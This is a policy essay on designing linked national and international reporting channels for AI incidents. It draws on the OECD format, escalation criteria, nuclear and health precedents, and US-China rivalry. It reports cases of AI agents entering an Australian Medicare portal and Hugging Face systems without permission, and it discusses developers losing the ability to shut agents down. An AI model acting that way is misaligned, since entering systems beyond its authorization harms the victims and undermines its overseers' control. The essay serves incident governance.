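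A country could also set up one national portal whose staff forward each report to the right agency. For example, staff at the US Coast Guard's National Response Center send reports of ecological damage to the environmental regulator and reports of train accidents to the railway regulator, so callers don't need to know which agency is responsible.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
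| One international body | Its analysts see every report and can spot patterns across countries | Governments have to agree on a treaty and let their companies' secrets leave the country |
| Linked national bodies | Each country keeps its own laws, and a few countries can start without the rest | One slow or unwilling authority can hold up a report that others need |
| National portal | A company or victim needs only one address | Reports stay in the country unless someone adds links abroad |

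A combination of national portals and a small international office looks most practical. Each country's portal would use a shared format, and the office would maintain that format and look for patterns in the reports. A few willing governments could begin without waiting for a treaty. Developers should also write directly to the affected party whenever they know who it is, so that they don't depend on a slow authority.

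The United States may soon have something like a portal. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer. It then asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report incidents to the federal government. A federal reporting process could give foreign governments a single American contact. But if defence officials run it, they might classify reports that other countries need.

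### What countries would have to agree on

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim derived the seven design choices in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* from nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. They were advising US policymakers, so the last column of this table extends their scheme to links between countries.

| Choice | Options | What linked countries would need |
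|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Goals can differ, but each report must state how recipients may use it |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments | One staffed contact point per country |
| Type of incident | Safety, security, rights | The same labels |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | A common minimum for telling another country |
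| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Can differ |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | The recipient protects it at least as well as the sender did |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Can differ, within the agreed limits on use |

The policy goal is the hardest of these to reconcile. Wei and Heim found that few systems combine learning with accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. Linking countries' reporting systems could combine them by accident. If a British institute forwarded a company's confidential report of a mistake to a foreign regulator, and the regulator used it to fine the company, other companies would stop reporting. The agreement would therefore have to limit what a recipient can do with a forwarded report, though the recipient could still investigate using its own legal powers.

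One channel can use several forms. The IAEA runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, and the US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees. In a channel for AI agents, a hotel manager who has lost bookings could answer five plain questions, while a developer would have to give the model version and list the agent's tools.

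Countries should forward only some incident reports to each other. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, near misses can be 300 times as common as harmful events. An authority could forward a report if the incident reached another country or exposed a fault in a product that people use there, and share only yearly counts of the rest.

CSET proposes a "federated" scheme, in which one government authority sets minimum requirements and other agencies and private organisations adapt them. It argues that separate state and industry schemes would produce data too inconsistent to combine. It wants a standard classification, with extra fields for particular industries, and suggests collecting some technical details automatically. But CSET designed the scheme for the United States, where the federal government can impose minimum requirements. No authority can impose them worldwide, so governments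 would have to negotiate them.

CSET's mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports would work well across borders. A developer might have to report in its own country, while the victim could report at home in their own language. Officials would need to recognise that both reports describe the same event, for instance by comparing times and server addresses. In the Hugging Face case, the victim published its account before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If OpenAI had already reported its earlier warnings, a search for matching reports might have connected them to the victim's account sooner.

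### The OECD's common format

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries could use as a starting point for a shared form. The OECD wants policymakers to use the criteria to understand incidents in different settings, identify high-risk systems, assess current and emerging risks, and evaluate effects on people and the planet.

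The OECD leaves each country to decide how to respond under its own policies and laws. This makes the format easier to adopt, because a country with no AI law could use it for voluntary reports. But adopting it would not oblige any company to report. A government would still have to decide who must report, how quickly, and whether to investigate or punish anyone. It would also need an agreement on when to tell other governments.

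A common reporting format is worth having even if countries' laws differ. Gomez and colleagues compare AI incident data with reports about medicines, which identify the exact product and batch. AI reports are often no more specific than "a medicine caused harm". If two countries recorded the model version in the same way, an analyst could discover that the same faulty update had affected a hospital in one and a bank in the other.

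But people can fill in the same form differently. When researchers compared an AI model's severity ratings with people's, the ratings differed in 20% of cases. National authorities would therefore need to practise on the same examples and compare their answers. Few companies could answer 29 questions well on the first day, so they should send a short notice first and the remaining answers later.

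### When should a country alert others?

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order and reaches one of three results: *escalate*, which calls for international action; *alert*, which means sharing information or offering help; or no action.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was an AI system among the causes? | If clearly not, no action. If unclear, continue while gathering evidence. |
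| 2. Scope | Is the system's field of use excluded? | The proposal excludes no fields |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has one of three especially dangerous things happened? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? | If so, assess their combined harm |
| 5. Harm | Is there harm of a recognised kind, and is it severe or catastrophic? | If severe or catastrophic, escalate |
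| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it still spreading across borders? | Escalate if harm has occurred in two countries, or if stopping it needs action abroad or it is irreversible; otherwise alert if it is still spreading across borders |
| 7. Permanent harm | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Was severe harm narrowly avoided, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? | If both, alert; otherwise no action |

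An assessor doesn't need proof that AI caused the incident. If the evidence is weak, the assessment continues while others investigate. The proposal excludes no field of use, not even defence, but Gomez and colleagues dropped a case about military targeting from their own trial because it was military. They would have to resolve this inconsistency before anyone could use the criteria, and governments would probably insist on excluding military uses.

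**Triggers that apply before harm.** Three events lead straight to escalation:

- a model has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a model that could greatly help people cause harm, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained;
- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down an AI system or a group of agents.

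*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) explains that early action matters because a developer may discover a theft but never see what the thief does with the model. California's rule, by contrast, requires a developer to report a stolen model only after a death or injury. The shutdown trigger, however, could miss incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could probably have stopped the agents that carried it out, but it did not know that it needed to. An assessor might therefore answer that OpenAI had kept control, even though nobody was exercising that control.

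Assessors look for patterns among small incidents by counting related ones together. Incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model or software component, count together if they happened within about 30 days. The limit is about 60 days for incidents with a shared context, such as a similar way of using agents, and about 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.

The 30-day limit looks too short. Anthropic's model filed one visa application in May and 19 more in August, at least 62 days later. All 20 appear to have had the same technical cause, yet an assessor following the limit would treat the May application as a separate event. EU rules for banks use six months and require a monthly check for related incidents. Six months would suit agents better, since companies often discover incidents long after they happen.

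A company can look for technical causes in its own records, but only someone with reports from several companies can find the same behaviour in different models. This is the best argument for an international office. Such an office would still miss some patterns, such as a Russian influence campaign that left no signal in any developer's systems and was uncovered by intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors.

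**Harm and spread.** The criteria cover ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to privacy or democratic norms, and five levels of severity. Small harms can be severe enough to escalate when counted together. Users of xAI's Grok were making as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image fell below the severity threshold, but Gomez and colleagues judged the total severe enough to escalate.

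If harm is still spreading, the assessor asks how, because the response depends on the route. Several companies may depend on the same faulty component, which its developer can withdraw. People may copy a harmful technique from one model to another, and nobody can withdraw it after that. Agents may also spread the problem by interacting.

Gomez and colleagues represent permanent harm with *D*, the share of the change that nobody can undo. *D* is 0 if everything can return to its earlier state and 1 if nothing can. An assessor estimates it separately for stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and repairing the wider damage to society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that stage and all later ones. Early on, the assessor uses the highest value that fits the evidence, because wrongly assuming that harm is reversible could waste the time available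 to limit it. This is sensible for stolen model weights, since nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. A loss of public trust is much harder to quantify.

At the near-miss stage, an alert is a request for other countries to check for the same weakness, not to join an emergency response.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and dropped three. These results are useful for finding faults in the criteria but can't show how reliable the criteria are, because the researchers both chose and assessed the cases. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

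The response to the Medicare breach could depend on whether an assessor decides that it had the same technical cause as the Hugging Face attack, which began 23 days later. The agent's run had presumably ended by the time OpenAI documented the breach, so none of the immediate triggers would apply. The known harm was limited, confined to Australia and no longer spreading. An assessor who looked at the breach alone would issue an alert at most, and might take no action. If the assessor decided that the two incidents shared a cause, they would count together, with harm in both Australia and the United States, and the assessor would escalate.

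This is a serious weakness in a system meant for international incidents. The criteria count the countries where harm occurred, but in the Medicare case the problem was that the victim was in one country and the evidence in another. A simpler rule would fix this by requiring that a country be notified whenever an agent from abroad enters a system there without permission, whether or not the harm is severe.

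### What nuclear power, health and aviation suggest

A similar rule already exists for nuclear accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours, and it announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention on early notification. A state must notify the IAEA if an accident could have radiological consequences across a border, however serious it is at home. The seven-level severity scale came four years later, and officials use it to inform the public, not to decide whether to notify. An AI agreement could also keep the duty to notify separate from the severity rating, since people can quickly establish that an agent reached a foreign server but may argue for weeks about how serious the incident was.

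Delay also led to stricter rules in public health. The disease SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. It spread to more than two dozen countries. Under the regulations that governments adopted in 2005, each country has a national contact point whose staff ask four questions about an outbreak:

- Is it serious?
- Is it unusual?
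- Could it spread to other countries?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to two of the four questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours, even if it hasn't confirmed the cause. Countries must always report four diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The Medicare breach would probably have met a similar test, because it was unusual and the same agents could have entered systems elsewhere. Four short questions are also easier to answer in a hurry than Gomez and colleagues' eight criteria, which could be used later to decide what kind of help to offer.

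Under the health rules, the 24 hours begin once the country has assessed the outbreak, so a government can gain time by assessing it slowly. An AI agreement should avoid this loophole by starting the reporting period when the developer first has good reason to think its agent entered someone else's system.

Countries could decide who investigates an AI incident by following international aviation rules, under which the country where a crash happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative. Investigators aim only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Under similar rules, Australia would lead the investigation of the Medicare breach, and the United States would take part as the developer's home country.

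Crash investigators usually have the wreckage, but Australia had little more than its own server records, and OpenAI, an American company, held the transcripts. Australia would achieve little by leading an investigation unless the United States agreed to make OpenAI preserve the transcripts and show them to the investigators. If an agent entered servers in 20 countries, it would also be unclear where the incident happened. When a plane crashes at sea, the country where it is registered leads the investigation. The equivalent for agents would be the developer's country, with the affected countries entitled to take part.

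### The Medicare breach with and without a linked system

No law required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach, so the existing route was an email to a public inbox. The table compares what happened with what might have happened in a linked system. The right-hand column rests on four assumptions:

- OpenAI must send a short notice within 24 hours of documenting that an agent has entered an outside system.
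- The US contact point forwards the notice within another 24 hours.
- The Australian contact point works around the clock and tells everyone who needs to know on the same day.
- Services Australia takes four days to confirm the flaw, as it did in September.

| Step | What happened in 2026 | Linked system (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 18 June | 18 June |
| OpenAI documents the breach | By 12 August | By 12 August |
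| OpenAI sends a notice | 10 September, to a public inbox | 13 August, to the US contact point |
| Australian officials read it | 11 September | 14 August |
| Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency, hears | 15 September | 14 August |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 18 August |
| Prime minister's office and cyber security coordinator hear | Nine days after the email | 14 August |
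| Australia asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | From 14 August, through a named contact |
| The public hears | 24 September | Once the portal is safe, on a date the government chooses |

With faster forwarding, Australian officials would have read about the breach 28 days sooner, 57 days after it happened instead of 85. Up to 55 of those 57 days were the time OpenAI took to find the breach in its records, which faster forwarding would not have shortened.

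The first notice would contain the time of the breach, the addresses involved, how the agent got in, what it read, and whether the flaw was still open. OpenAI's actual email covered much of this. In it, OpenAI explained that the model could make the server carry out instructions without a password, named the affected page, listed what the model had done, and offered supporting evidence. That was enough for a first notice, but the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

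OpenAI would send a fuller report within, say, 72 hours, with the model version, its instructions and tools, and any other systems it had tried to enter. Information Age reports that before it turned to the portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Bot Mutiny reports that it reached four Australian government systems in all. A national contact point could use OpenAI's single report to warn every agency concerned.

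Each recipient would get different information. Services Australia and the Signals Directorate would need the exact method to repair the portal. Ministers would get a summary. Other governments could get an alert without Australian details, advising them to check whether agents had tried to enter their statistics portals. OpenAI would keep the full transcripts for investigators.

The least certain assumption is that the Australian contact point would recognise the importance of the notice. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, found that OpenAI's timing and method of disclosure were inadequate, and that the government had designed its procedures for malicious cyberattacks, not for an event like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.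 They might have taken just as long to act on a faster notice. Joint exercises, in which each country practises with invented incidents, would reduce that risk.

Informal contact cannot replace a reporting system. Acting prime minister Richard Marles said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September, according to Guardian reporting cited by Bot Mutiny.

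### China's rules and the rivalry with the United States

China was one of the first countries to require AI incident reports. Under an August 2023 regulation on generative AI, providers must give users a way to report problems and must report "illegal content" to the government, according to Wei and Heim, who described the law as of July 2025. A duty to accept complaints would be valuable anywhere, because users often notice an agent's mistakes before the developer does.

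The duty to report illegal content fits agents poorly, because an agent can delete a foreign company's database without producing any illegal content. Countries also disagree about which content should be illegal. A linked system should leave out reports about speech, since it could otherwise help one government pursue people for speech that is lawful in another country.

In 2025 China's foreign ministry published a plan that supports sharing threat information and developing emergency responses globally. Wei and Heim caution that it is unclear how officials would put this into practice. Other governments can ask China about the plan, but it does not commit China to reporting particular incidents.

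Many people doubt that China and the United States would tell each other about failures in a technology that both consider strategically important. The nuclear convention gives some reason to think they might, since the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it during the Cold War. But a government that hid a nuclear accident could expect its neighbours to detect the radiation. An agent can enter a foreign server unnoticed, so a government has more to gain by staying silent.

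Governments may also struggle to trust each other's reports. A state whose spies were caught in a foreign network could falsely claim that an AI agent had got out of control. The country receiving the report would need evidence, such as transcripts, which the sender would be reluctant to share. A government might also mistake an honest report of an accident for an admission of espionage.

A channel between the two countries would therefore have to be very limited at first. Each might agree to warn the other if an agent was still active in the other's hospitals, power grid or military networks and its developer could not stop it. Both would benefit, because an unexplained intrusion into those networks could look like the start of an attack. Countries that trust each other more, such as the United States and Australia, could set up their own channel without waiting for this one.

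### Secrecy, repeated reports and the power to compel

Governments and companies have good reasons to keep parts of a report secret. When OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the flaw in the portal had apparently not been fixed, so anyone who obtained the email could have tried the same method. Most recipients should therefore get less information. Another country usually needs to know which model was involved, what kind of failure occurred and what to check, but not the victim's name or the exact attack.

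The same restraint would make the system less attractive to attackers. A central database of every country's unfixed weaknesses would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign spies. Linked national databases would limit how much a thief could take from any one of them, but they would create more places to break into, and some countries would protect theirs badly. The international office should hold only short, coded records, while detailed logs should stay with the company or the investigating authority.

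Another channel would mean another set of forms, as companies object, if governments added an international report to the existing ones. With a common format, a company could answer the shared questions once, and the portal's staff could send those answers to each authority, along with answers to any extra questions required by local law. Deadlines would still differ, and in practice a company would have to meet the shortest one, which is a good reason to keep the first notice short. A report in one country must also not count as an admission in another, or lawyers will advise companies to file as few reports as possible.

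The hardest problem to solve is that an AI office could not compel anyone to report, just as neither the IAEA nor the WHO can fine a government that stays silent. A voluntary network would not have helped with the Medicare breach if OpenAI had chosen not to use it. But it could help willing companies reach the right people, and difficulty doing so was part of the problem in Australia.

Only national law can force companies to report. The developer's home country has the most power because it can order the company to hand over records, so a system without an American reporting duty would have a large gap. Other countries could make reporting a condition of selling AI services to their residents, as the EU does for the most powerful models. Australia may move toward mandatory reporting. Its review recommended considering mandatory reports with a deadline, but the proposals set no rule or start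 date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

A condition of sale works less well in a small market, since a developer might withdraw its product rather than comply. It also wouldn't apply to a foreign developer that sells nothing in the country but whose agent breaks into a server there. Several countries could strengthen their position by adopting the same condition and accepting a single shared report. A developer would then have only one form to complete after an incident, and would risk losing all those markets if it hid the incident.
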